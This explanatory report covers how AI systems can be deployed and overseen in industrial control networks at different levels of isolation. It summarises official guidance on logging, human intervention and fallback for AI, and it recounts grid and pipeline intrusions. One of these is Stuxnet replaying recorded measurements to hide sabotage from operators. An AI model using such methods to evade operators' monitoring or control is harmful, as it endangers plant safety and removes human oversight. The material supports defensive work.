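# AI in Air-Gapped Industrial Control Networks and the Limits of Oversight from the Cloud

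## Industrial control networks and the ways AI can be connected to them

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as power plant turbines, substation breakers, and pipeline pumps and valves. Information technology (IT) means office computing, such as email and accounting. OT used to run on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols, and it had few or no connections outside the site. It now uses many of the same operating systems and network standards as IT, and many companies have connected it to their business networks or to cloud services. Other companies keep it separate, some of them completely.

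Both kinds of site are now starting to use AI. When a model runs in a provider's data centre, the provider's engineers can read its logs, change it or cut off a customer at any time. If a plant runs a copy on a server with no outside connection, the provider can do none of this over a network. How much oversight remains depends on where the AI sits in the plant's network, what it is allowed to do there, and which connections the site keeps.

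### One measurement, from the turbine to the head office

A gas-fired power plant measures the temperature of the exhaust gas as it leaves the turbine. The standard reference on how such a reading travels is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current revision in September 2023. Engineers commonly describe the reading's route with the Purdue model, which divides industrial networks into layers, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5.

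At level 0, a sensor converts the heat into a signal. This level also includes the actuators, which are the valves, breakers, switches and motors that change the process. In this example, the actuator is the fuel valve. The sensor's signal goes to a controller at level 1, a small industrial computer that runs a control program stored in its memory. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC). It compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, computes a correction and sends it to the valve. The new valve position changes the temperature, the sensor measures the change, and the loop begins again. Control loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. No human could keep up with the fastest loops, which is one reason controllers are used.

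Level 2 supervises a whole unit or process. In a power plant, a distributed control system (DCS) does this with a supervisory computer that sends set points to many local controllers and collects their data. This is the first level at which the operator sees our temperature, on a screen that also shows alarms and past values and lets the operator change the set point. Equipment scattered over a large area, such as a pipeline or a power grid, instead uses supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls remote stations, for instance every five or sixty seconds, and sends commands back by cable, radio or satellite. A plant's DCS has to communicate with the grid's SCADA system so that output matches demand. Even a generating plant whose owner doesn't want office connectivity therefore has a reason to exchange data with an outside organisation.

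Level 3 covers the site as a whole. Its best-known component is the historian, a database of time-stamped plant measurements that engineers use, for example, to compare this month's exhaust temperatures with last year's. A copy of the data may also go to the business networks at levels 4 and 5, where planners use it for maintenance budgets or fuel purchases. Many operators put a buffer network between level 3 and the business networks, and all permitted traffic must pass through it. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between adjacent levels, so that a computer in the accounts department has no direct path to a controller.

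A safety instrumented system operates independently of this chain. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers set in advance. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities typically have such systems. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate even from the ordinary control system, so that a fault in one would leave the other intact, though some newer designs let the two exchange data. This separation also protects against AI errors, because a safety system that no AI can write to will still shut the process down after an AI gives bad advice.

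### Why safety and availability come before secrecy

In a typical office system, the first concern is the confidentiality and integrity of data. In OT, according to NIST, integrity and availability usually come before confidentiality, and safety comes before all three. Someone who steals a turbine's exhaust temperature records learns something about how the company runs it, but a controller that stops for a minute or works from a falsified reading can damage the turbine or injure people nearby.

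The harm can also spread to other infrastructure, even when no data is stolen. NIST describes a possible chain of events that begins when a microwave link fails in a grid operator's SCADA system. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a transmission substation loses power. The resulting imbalance causes a wide blackout, which affects the gas production, refineries, water treatment and pipelines that run on electricity.

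Because of these priorities, restarting a computer may not be an option when the process it controls runs continuously. Staff plan outages days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the plant both test a software update before anyone installs it, and some systems need revalidation afterwards. Equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five in an office, and older devices may lack encryption, error logging or even passwords. NIST tells anyone who wants to add protection that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." The rule also applies to the oversight of AI, because switching off a model that a running process depends on may itself be hazardous unless the plant has prepared something to take over.

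### Which AI sits at which level

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* describes where AI fits in this scheme. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with the AI Security Center of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary. BP and several suppliers of network and security products, including Cisco, Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

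Its four principles ask operators to understand AI, to examine whether a given use in OT is worth the risk, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafes. In its announcement, NSA (2025) highlighted the advice to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks and, where appropriate, to push data out of the OT environment to a separate AI system. Official advice in this field is still new. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) began the revision of the institute's 2023 guide and proposed new or expanded material on AI, machine learning and cloud services.

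The agencies sort AI uses by Purdue level. The table below summarizes their list, which includes both established and potential uses and is not a survey of what plants run.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of training data; data for spotting significant deviations |
| 1, local control | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models inside the controller for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
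| 2, local supervision | DCS, SCADA, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Maintenance forecasts from historian data; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Company IT | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

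Most AI at levels 0 to 3 consists of predictive models, which learn from past measurements and return a number or a category, such as the likelihood that a bearing will fail within a month. Large language models, which generate text in response to text, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Predictive models suit the lower levels because a small one can run on a controller's modest hardware, and engineers can test its output against measured outcomes. Language models usually include some randomness, so the same question may get different answers, and they can produce plausible but false statements. For these reasons, CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

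The division by level is only a tendency, and commercial pressure works against it. The agencies report that vendors increasingly build AI into devices, and that some of these products may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on-site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to insist that the operator controls whether AI features are on or off.

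### Advising, monitoring and acting

An AI system's Purdue level describes its position in the network, but the damage it can do depends mainly on whether it has write access. CISA distinguishes passive AI, which makes recommendations that staff can accept or reject, from active AI, which influences control directly. It is useful to treat network monitoring as a third role, because it concerns the plant's computers and their traffic rather than the physical process.

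An advisory system can read data and inform staff but cannot write to the control system. The joint guidance gives a fictional example of a model meant to detect potential failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance, cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk it lists for this use is that staff replace equipment too early, although a failure that the model misses could easily cost more. With a month's notice, engineers have time to inspect the generator and disagree with the model. An operator who asks for advice during a disturbance has far less time to check the answer, and a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action even though the AI has no direct control over the equipment. The agencies also worry that staff who rely on the model may gradually lose the skill to run the equipment without it.

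Monitoring AI reads a copy of the network traffic and looks for departures from the normal pattern. This method suits OT because, as NIST observes, OT traffic is more repeatable and predictable than office traffic. A tool that only raises alarms is in effect advisory, but some security products also block suspicious traffic on their own. NIST urges operators to consider the effect on the plant before using these products, and suggests that some may prefer to install them higher in the network, at the edge of the buffer zone. The concern is presumably that a false alarm could block a legitimate command to a valve, which would make the security tool a source of interference in the process.

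AI can act on the process by changing set points, rewriting control logic or running inside the controller. CISA and its partners advise caution because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They want operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, and every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. The first measure is hard to apply at the lower levels of control, because a person can approve a new set point or a new version of the control program, but not corrections made every few milliseconds. For those corrections, protection has to come from limits that engineers set beforehand and equipment at the site enforces.

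### Five degrees of connection

The remaining variable is the link to the outside. The word "air-gapped" is a poor guide to it, since people use it for anything from a room with no cables to a network behind a strict firewall. A finer scale comes from Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, who define five regimes:

| Regime | Connection to the outside | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
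|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband link to the cloud | Cloud, or cloud and site together | Continuously, under the provider's management |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours computing on site | On site, with the cloud as fallback | Frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and synchronises periodically | On site | Scheduled windows |
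| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | On site | Signed files over controlled channels, including approved one-way links |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to external networks | On site, with everything loaded beforehand | Controlled manual transfer, with checks before activation |

The scale is a proposal by two authors, not an established standard. They work for a company that sells software in this area, they had the wider Internet of Things in mind as well as industry, and they tested their ideas on a single-board computer, not in a plant. They also point out that the scale does not measure connectivity alone, since a C0 and a C1 system may have identical network links and differ only in where the model runs. The scale is useful because each regime has its own means of updating and its own main dangers. The chief worry at C0 and C1 is data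 leaking out over the network, while at C3 and C4 it shifts to tampering with the update supply chain, removable media and insiders.

A one-way link, or data diode, is a connection whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis classify a site with such a link as C3 rather than C4, although operators who have one often consider their network air-gapped. They use NIST's strict definition, in which an air gap is an interface with no physical connection, and every transfer across it is manual and under human control. A permanently installed one-way link meets neither condition, because it is a physical connection and data can cross it continuously without anyone carrying or approving each transfer.

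The distinction matters a great deal for oversight, because an outward link lets people elsewhere follow an AI system live, while at a C4 site they learn nothing until somebody brings out a copy. However, the label C3 doesn't specify the direction of the link. In the scheme, the one-way link is a channel for bringing updates in, but an outward link only carries information out and cannot deliver an update. Two C3 sites may therefore give outsiders quite different powers. A single company may also span several regimes, with a language model at C0 in its offices, a maintenance model at C3 beside the historian, and a safety system at C4 behind both.

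### What overseeing an AI system involves

Oversight has five functions. Observing means seeing what the AI system receives and produces. Judging means deciding whether that behaviour is acceptable. If the maintenance model suddenly recommends a turbine inspection, for example, someone has to work out whether the turbine has worn or the model has drifted, meaning it has lost accuracy because the plant no longer resembles its training data. Intervening means overruling, restricting or stopping the system. Updating means replacing or correcting the model, its rules or the documents it draws on, and includes withdrawing a version found to be faulty. Recording means keeping a log that lets an investigator reconstruct what the system did and on what inputs.

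In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to log and monitor the inputs and outputs of AI components, define thresholds for safe behaviour, create points at which a human can step in, and update and validate models regularly. The log should also identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines, so that nobody later mistakes its actions for an operator's.

In cloud-hosted oversight, the provider, a vendor or the operator watches and restricts the AI from servers outside the site, and all five functions can run over the same two-way connection. Without that connection, some functions may still be possible when others are not, because their requirements differ. Observing from outside requires data to leave the plant. Updating requires data to enter, but can often wait for a maintenance window. Intervening requires a command to reach the plant in time. Judging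 can happen wherever someone who understands the plant has the data. A log can stay on site for months, provided that outsiders have grounds to trust it when they read it. The question for each regime and each role of AI is therefore which of the five functions anyone outside the site can still perform, and how fast.

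## Why power plants, substations and pipelines are separated from office networks

Modbus, a 1979 industrial protocol that many plants still use, cannot check who sent a message. A controller that receives a correctly formatted command to open a valve will open it, whether the command came from the operator's screen or a stranger's laptop. Several other industrial protocols have the same weakness in their original form. Their designers assumed that anyone able to connect to the network had permission to be there.

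Offices usually fix a security weakness by installing an update or buying a newer machine. Plants can do this only slowly, because their equipment runs for decades and every update has to wait for testing and an outage. In a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 42% called legacy equipment that they cannot patch their biggest cybersecurity risk (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026).

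Newer devices have better defences, but these work only if someone switches them on. In December 2025, intruders disabled controllers at Polish wind and solar farms by loading corrupted software onto them. Some of the controllers could check the software's digital signature before loading it, but none of those had the feature enabled, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. The report adds that a known flaw would have let the intruders bypass the check anyway.

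Operators therefore put much of their protection at the network boundary. A firewall can block a message that the controller would have accepted, and staff can update or replace the firewall without stopping the turbine. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that in actual incidents attackers moved quickly from entry to impact where networks were flat and weakly segmented, while a well-designed architecture made the same intrusions slower and easier to notice.

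The drawback of separation is that equipment inside the boundary still accepts commands without checking them. An old controller will carry out bad commands from an AI system that is inside the boundary and has write access, just as it would from an intruder.

### Ukraine, 2015: through the remote-access connection

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial response team, published an account in February 2016, and Lee, Assante and Conway published *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* in March. According to these accounts, the intruders had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through email attachments. They collected staff passwords and used them to log in to the control networks over the companies' own remote-access connections. They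 then opened substation breakers with the same tools that staff used to open them.

The companies had a firewall between their office and control networks, but it allowed remote access for work, and a stolen password was apparently enough to get through. The intruders sent commands from valid accounts, so neither the firewall nor the control software blocked them. The intruders also damaged communication equipment at the substations, which prevented dispatchers from closing the breakers remotely.

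Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within hours. The companies recovered this quickly because they still had people who knew how to run the grid manually. They had to operate without full remote control for some time afterwards.

The security company Dragos attributes the attack and another Ukrainian outage in 2016 to a group it calls ELECTRUM. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that in 2025 Dragos found several state-aligned groups collecting configuration and alarm files to learn how particular control loops work. An intruder with this knowledge no longer has to guess what a command will do, so relying on the boundary alone is more dangerous.

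### Colonial Pipeline, 2021: a shutdown without an intrusion into OT

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the US Gulf Coast to the East Coast. On 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's IT network. The intruders had logged in through an old remote-access account that the company no longer meant to use and that required only a password. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told the US Senate the following month that the company stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the control network. Mandiant, the firm that investigated, found no evidence that the intruders had reached that network.

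Colonial Pipeline halted 8,850 km of pipeline, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week, according to *CI Fortify*, a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security authority. TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege* reports that the shutdown lasted six days and that a state of emergency affected 17 states.

Separation did not keep the fuel moving, even though the ransomware apparently stayed in the office network. On the morning of the attack, the company could not be sure that the boundary had held, so it cautiously stopped the pipeline. To keep pumping, it would have needed a quick way to cut every link between the two networks, and confidence that the pipeline could run without whatever the office network supplied.

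### Poland, December 2025: a side entrance

On 29 December 2025, during snowy, cold weather, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two combined heat and power plants. They attempted three kinds of damage, with quite different outcomes.

Each of the wind and solar farms used a single device as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Its login was reachable from the internet and did not require a second factor. Many sites had divided their internal networks into segments, but this depended on the same device's configuration, so once the intruders had administrator rights on it, they could reach every segment. They disabled the controllers that linked the sites to the grid operators, who lost communication and remote control, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska concluded that the intruders could have disrupted generation too, but that even the loss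 of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

At the larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, suspicious activity had begun in March. The intruders eventually gained privileged accounts that let them move freely across the organisation's systems. On 29 December they tried to spread software that destroys data, but security software on the individual computers detected and blocked it. The boundary had failed months earlier, so the plant depended on this second layer of defence inside it.

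The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, took investigators more than three months to explain. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a route that, as far as the team knows, nobody had seen in a real attack before. Repeated attempts to log in to the plant's firewall failed. But the plant also had a controller with a built-in mobile modem, which communicated with the regional grid operator over a private mobile network where any connected device could contact any other. The intruders entered this network from a wind farm, found the plant's controller, logged in with its default password and used it to reach the plant's control network.

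The intruders spent about a week exploring the network, then stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down, but customers never lost heat. The operators began resetting the controllers and reloading the control programs from backups at around 7:30 in the morning, while the intruders were still in the network.

The people who used the private mobile network may have trusted it because it was not on the public internet. The grid operators had restricted how control traffic could travel over it, but had set no rules for the mobile routers' administration pages. CERT Polska found that the faulty configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It advises plants to treat any such network they cannot verify as no safer than the internet.

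This case also shows how easily evidence on site can be lost. When the operators reset the controllers, they erased the logs stored on them, and the intruders wrecked the device they had come in through. Staff at the plant had first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake, which was plausible because maintenance was under way. An AI system's log could be lost in the same way if the only copy were on the machine running the system.

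### Stuxnet: across an air gap

None of the networks in these three cases was air-gapped. The uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran is widely believed to have been air-gapped, but the Stuxnet malware still damaged it. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists it as the first malware to target OT. In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

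Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec analyzed Stuxnet in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). It could spread on removable drives and in the project files that engineers use to program controllers, so it needed no outside network link. An infected drive or laptop plugged in during ordinary work was enough. Once Stuxnet reached the right controllers, it changed the speed of the motors they governed while playing back measurements it had recorded earlier, so the operators' screens showed a normal process.

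The gap did limit Stuxnet's makers. They could not count on sending it instructions after it had entered, so they had to build in the whole sabotage routine beforehand. A developer who supplies an AI model to an air-gapped plant faces much the same limit, because any fault in the model stays there until someone carries in a correction. Stuxnet also replayed earlier measurements, so a person or an AI that saw only the values reported by the controller would have found nothing wrong. A wide outward link would only have sent the false values to more people.

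### What the rules require

None of the four main sets of rules for these sectors requires an air gap. Three are binding in the United States: the NERC standard CIP-005 for the bulk power system, the federal regulation 10 CFR 73.54 for nuclear plants, and the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) pipeline directives. The fourth, IEC 62443, is an international series of standards for industrial control systems in any sector.

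| Rule | Who has to follow it | Separation or controlled access? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-005 | Owners of high- and medium-impact systems in the bulk power system | Controlled access |
| 10 CFR 73.54 | Licensees of US nuclear power plants | Protection in general; the regulator's guidance adds one-way separation |
| TSA pipeline directives | Pipeline operators that TSA has designated as critical | Segmentation that lets OT keep working if IT fails |
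| IEC 62443 | Companies that adopt it or have to by contract or law | Depends on the security level chosen |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for large power plants and high-voltage transmission. One of them, CIP-005-7, in force since October 2022, requires owners to draw an "electronic security perimeter" around networked systems. Traffic may cross it only at identified access points, and the owner must give a reason for each permission and block everything else. Staff who connect from outside must go through an intermediate computer and log in with more than one factor. The owner must also be able to see and cut off vendors' remote sessions. In September 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proposed approving a successor, CIP-005-8, which accommodates virtual machines.

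These measures address the weakness that the intruders exploited in Ukraine, but they would not apply to most similar companies in the US, because local distribution largely falls outside NERC's authority. Most individual wind and solar farms that NERC covers count as low-impact and follow lighter rules in another standard, CIP-003. Since 1 April 2026, the current version of CIP-003 has also required these farms' owners to have ways to identify and disable vendors' remote access. NERC's CIP-015 standard deals with monitoring inside the perimeter.

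The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) 2009 cybersecurity regulation requires licensees to provide "high assurance" that they have protected the computers behind safety, security and emergency functions against cyberattack, but it does not prescribe a network architecture. The separation comes from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes one acceptable way to comply. It arranges a plant's networks in security levels and lets data flow only outwards from the two most protected levels. US plants accordingly isolate their most critical systems with air gaps or one-way links. The rules may loosen, however. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, including those on reactor security, and to issue the final versions within 18 months.

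TSA issued its pipeline directives in the months after the Colonial shutdown. Their central requirement, apparently in response to the shutdown, is that operators segment their networks so that a compromise of the IT system does not disrupt OT, or vice versa. Operators must also list the dependencies between the two systems and prepare to isolate the two systems from each other during an incident. The directives expire after about a year unless TSA renews them, and in November 2024 the agency proposed a permanent regulation to replace them.

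Many engineers describe this separation using terms from the IEC 62443 standards. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, such as the controllers of one boiler. A conduit is a group of communication channels between zones, such as the link between those controllers and the historian. The designer assesses the risk to each zone, gives it a target security level from 1 to 4 and protects the conduits accordingly. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental misuse, and level 4 against a skilled and highly motivated attacker with extensive resources.

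Under IEC 62443, logical segmentation by configuration is enough at security level 1. From level 2, the control network must be capable of physical segmentation. From level 3, it must also have its own network services and an "island mode", in which it can block all communication across its boundary. A company that complies with the standard may therefore have anything from a configured firewall to an almost completely independent control network.

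*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones but roughly half the financial losses and safety impacts. This fits the idea that boundaries limit damage more than they prevent entry. But only 22% of respondents reported any incident, so the comparison rests on a few dozen cases. Regulated companies may also be larger and better staffed.

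### CI Fortify and the ability to cut the connections

Government advice has recently gone beyond everyday separation. In October 2025, under the name CI Fortify, the Australian Signals Directorate asked operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to keep delivering critical services for three months with their vital OT cut off from the internet and all other networks, including their own corporate one. Operators should also be able to rebuild those systems completely from offline backups, in case an intruder was already inside when the connections were cut.

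CISA launched its own version on 5 May 2026. It asked operators to plan for safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months" rather than for a fixed period. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA told them to assume that in a conflict their telecommunications, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and that "threat actors will have some access to the OT network". The law firm Crowell, in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, says operators may have to work without vendor support, remote monitoring, cloud-hosted tools and business network services. Cloud-hosted oversight of an AI system would therefore stop when intruders might be in the OT network.

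Both programmes are guidance and have no legal force. CISA has begun pilot assessments of how well individual operators could manage, but its regional offices, which are key to this work, have lost many staff.

On 28 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), CISA and other partners published joint advice, led by the Directorate, on how to isolate systems. It distinguishes physical separation, in which vital and non-vital systems share no active equipment, from isolation, the ability to disconnect and keep operating. A plant with entirely separate switches and cables may still be unable to run alone because it needs something at the other end of a permitted connection.

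Many of these dependencies are easy to overlook. If operators' accounts are on a corporate identity server, they may be unable to log in to their own screens once the link is down. Control computers may rely on the office network to translate machine names into addresses, or to renew the certificates they use to recognise one another. Without a shared time signal, clocks slowly drift apart, and engineers can no longer put the logs of different machines in the right order. OT software may also run as a virtual machine on hardware it shares with office systems, and unplugging a network cable does not separate the two.

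Operators may need to reach a licence server or the business network to restore a system, according to a CISA warning cited by JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense in the trade magazine POWER. Without that connection, a plant with a perfect backup could still be unable to start the software. An AI product that checks its licence or loads its model from the vendor's cloud would add another such dependency.

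The Directorate recommends cutting connections in stages. In its example of a fictional transmission company, staff first disable access for remote workers, then remote access from within the company's premises. Next they cut all links between OT and other systems, then the less important links to other OT networks, and finally the remaining links. Operators should set the trigger for each stage in advance and keep a printed copy of the plan. They should also test the isolation of all vital systems together, since testing one system alone may not reveal how it depends on the others.

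Full physical isolation is not feasible everywhere. A pipeline or distribution grid extends over hundreds of kilometres and may depend on a telephone company's lines. Operators of these systems are advised to use dedicated fibres where they can, encrypt everything that crosses someone else's network, and treat the carrier as potentially hostile. Segmentation that exists only in the configuration of shared equipment, which the Polish wind farms had relied on, is considered "minimally effective" and acceptable only as an interim measure.

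### How separated sites really are

There is no census of industrial networks, so the evidence comes from surveys, scans and assessors' experience. Most of it suggests that these networks are less separated than their operators believe.

In the 2025 SANS survey, only 17% of respondents used no cloud services in their OT or IT networks. The question covered both, so we cannot tell from this figure how many control networks had a cloud connection. The survey also found that 31% had no formal central inventory of the remote-access points into their control systems, or no inventory at all, so these organisations cannot know whether they are isolated. Half of the incidents in the survey involved unauthorised access from outside.

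Palo Alto Networks fingerprinted 19.6 million OT devices and services exposed to the internet in 2024, more than four times as many as the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). Several of the products seen most often manage heating, ventilation or other building systems, so the count is evidence that exposure is common in OT broadly defined, but it doesn't establish that millions of machines such as turbines are online.

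AI has begun to create new connections. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a 2026 SANS survey in which 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the operational deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly over a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether the AI could do so. According to the report, this is because such a system usually combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, none of which documents what the combination can do.

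Security leaders and practitioners disagree about whether a site could manage without its connections. In the main SANS survey for 2026, all the security leaders who answered expected their plants to keep running if the IT network was fully compromised: 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to run temporarily on manual controls. But only 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central SCADA or DCS control. Another 34% said their processes were partially capable of this, and 40% did not know. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) notes that the sample of leaders was smaller.

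The 48-hour question was about working without the control system, whereas an isolated plant under CI Fortify would ideally keep its SCADA or DCS and lose only its outside connections. The result therefore does not mean that 85% of plants would fail the Australian three-month target. If an intruder has damaged the control system too, as in Ukraine, only manual operation remains. The 40% who did not know are probably more worrying, since their answer suggests that many sites have never tried running without the control system.

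Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports a finding from the same survey that is more relevant to long isolation: 58% of respondents estimated that they would have to stop operating within a year if they lost their main automation vendor. It also reports that the most frequently cited types of incident were ransomware and compromised credentials or identities shared between IT and OT, so shared accounts are a route for intruders as well as a hidden dependency.

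### The case against relying on air gaps

Critics argue that real air gaps are rare. Sean McGurk, then a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in 2011 that his teams had assessed hundreds of private-sector sites and never found a control network fully separated from the company's business network. On average, they found 11 direct connections. Some sectors, above all nuclear power, have changed a great deal since then, but Castellanos similarly observed in POWER in 2026 that most utilities are less isolated than they assume and that audits frequently find undisclosed connections.

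Another objection is that isolation is not always practical. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, calls the usual recommendations great advice that arrived 15 or 20 years late. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), he argues that some decades-old systems cannot be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems, and that guidelines written without knowledge of such sites give their owners no realistic path. WaterISAC, the water industry's security body, agrees in part. Its *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) acknowledges that complete physical isolation at every site is not feasible for many utilities, and recommends that they strengthen boundaries and remove hidden dependencies.

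Isolation also creates ongoing security problems. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems fall behind on patches and are harder to monitor from outside. Staff rely more on removable media, and the machines that check those media for malware may also miss updates. Attackers already use removable media to get in. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24% of respondents named compromised removable media as an entry point in 2026, up from 15% the year before.

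The most serious criticism of separation is that it gives operators false reassurance. Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks told Help Net Security that many organisations still treat OT as an air-gapped island, and so begin their defence only when an attacker reaches the plant floor. His company sells products that monitor the network edge, so he has an interest in this view, but the smaller Polish plant fits his description fairly well. Its firewall held, but the intruders entered through a connection that nobody treated as part of the boundary.

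These arguments are a strong case against trusting an air gap that nobody has checked, but a much weaker case against separating the networks at all. Three of the four incidents involved remote-access accounts or gateways that a password alone could open, and forcing an intruder to look for another way in gives people more time in which they may notice. The cost argument also depends on the site. A gas-fired plant behind one fence can plausibly build its own identity server and time source, while a rural water utility with dozens of unmanned pumping stations may never be able to.

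Operators can test a claim that a network is isolated. The Directorate advises them to inspect routing tables, regularly try to connect between the critical and non-critical networks in both directions, and alert staff if any attempt succeeds. These checks will not find an infected USB drive, and they will find a forgotten modem only if testers test the network behind it.

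## What can cross the boundary: buffer zones, one-way links and carried media

Even a well-isolated plant has to exchange some data with the outside. Planners want production figures, vendors need to diagnose faults, and software updates have to get in. An AI system adds more traffic, such as measurements for training and new versions of the model. Operators have four main ways to move this data across the boundary. The delays in the table are rough and vary by site.

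| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who can start a transfer | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall, buffer zone and jump host | Remote sessions, updates, permitted commands | Data, screen images | Either side, within the rules | Fractions of a second, plus any wait for approval |
| Brokered push | Replies to the plant's own connections | Data that the plant selects | Only the plant | Seconds to minutes |
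| Outward one-way link | Nothing | Data that the plant selects | Only the plant | Usually seconds |
| Carried media | Files on an approved drive or disc | Files on a drive or disc | A person with permission to enter | Hours to weeks |

### Firewalls, buffer zones and jump hosts

A firewall has rules about which machines may connect and by which protocol, and it blocks all other connections. A buffer zone, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), is a small network with a firewall on each side. No connection runs straight through it. At our gas-fired plant, the historian at level 3 copies its data to a second historian in the buffer zone, and planners who want exhaust temperatures query the copy. An intruder who takes over a planner's computer can attack the copy, but needs a further step to reach the original.

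People who need remote access to the control network go through a jump host, a hardened computer in the buffer zone that serves as the only entry point. A turbine vendor's engineer, for example, logs in to the jump host with a password and a second factor, then opens a second session from it to a workstation inside. The engineer's own laptop never joins the control network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, strongly recommends jump hosts because they put a login in front of old equipment that has none. CISA and its partners had already advised in December 2025 that any new remote connection for AI should go through the site's existing buffer zone or jump host.

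The jump host also lets site staff watch what outsiders do. Help Net Security's *AppGate gives OT supervisors live monitoring and session termination controls* (2026) describes a product that enters the password itself, so the outside vendor never learns it, and lets a supervisor end the session at any time. The product won't start a session it can't record. This guarantees a record of every session, but a broken recorder could also keep out the only engineer who can repair a turbine. CISA therefore wants operators to keep emergency accounts that are short-lived and strictly audited.

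This design fails when an intruder has a valid login, as in Ukraine, or when the rules allow more than anyone intended. Monitoring inside the network is a weak backstop because, according to CISA, it typically doesn't detect abuse of remote access until malicious commands have been sent. The firewall and the jump host also run software that people can reach from outside, so they need patches more often than the equipment behind them.

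### Pushing data out through a broker

A stricter firewall rejects every connection attempted from outside. Instead, a server inside the plant connects out to a broker, a server in the buffer zone that passes messages on to approved recipients. The plant chooses which signals to send and when. If the broker fails, the plant keeps running but outsiders stop receiving data, and the sending server can store readings until the broker is back.

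In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners prefer this arrangement for AI because a cloud AI platform that fetches data for itself needs a permanent account on the historian and an open path to it, and anyone who takes over the platform gets both. They want operators to push out only the features or summaries that the model needs, so that the AI system is "not a persistent attack path into OT". When data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are holding areas where staff can check and record outgoing data before it leaves.

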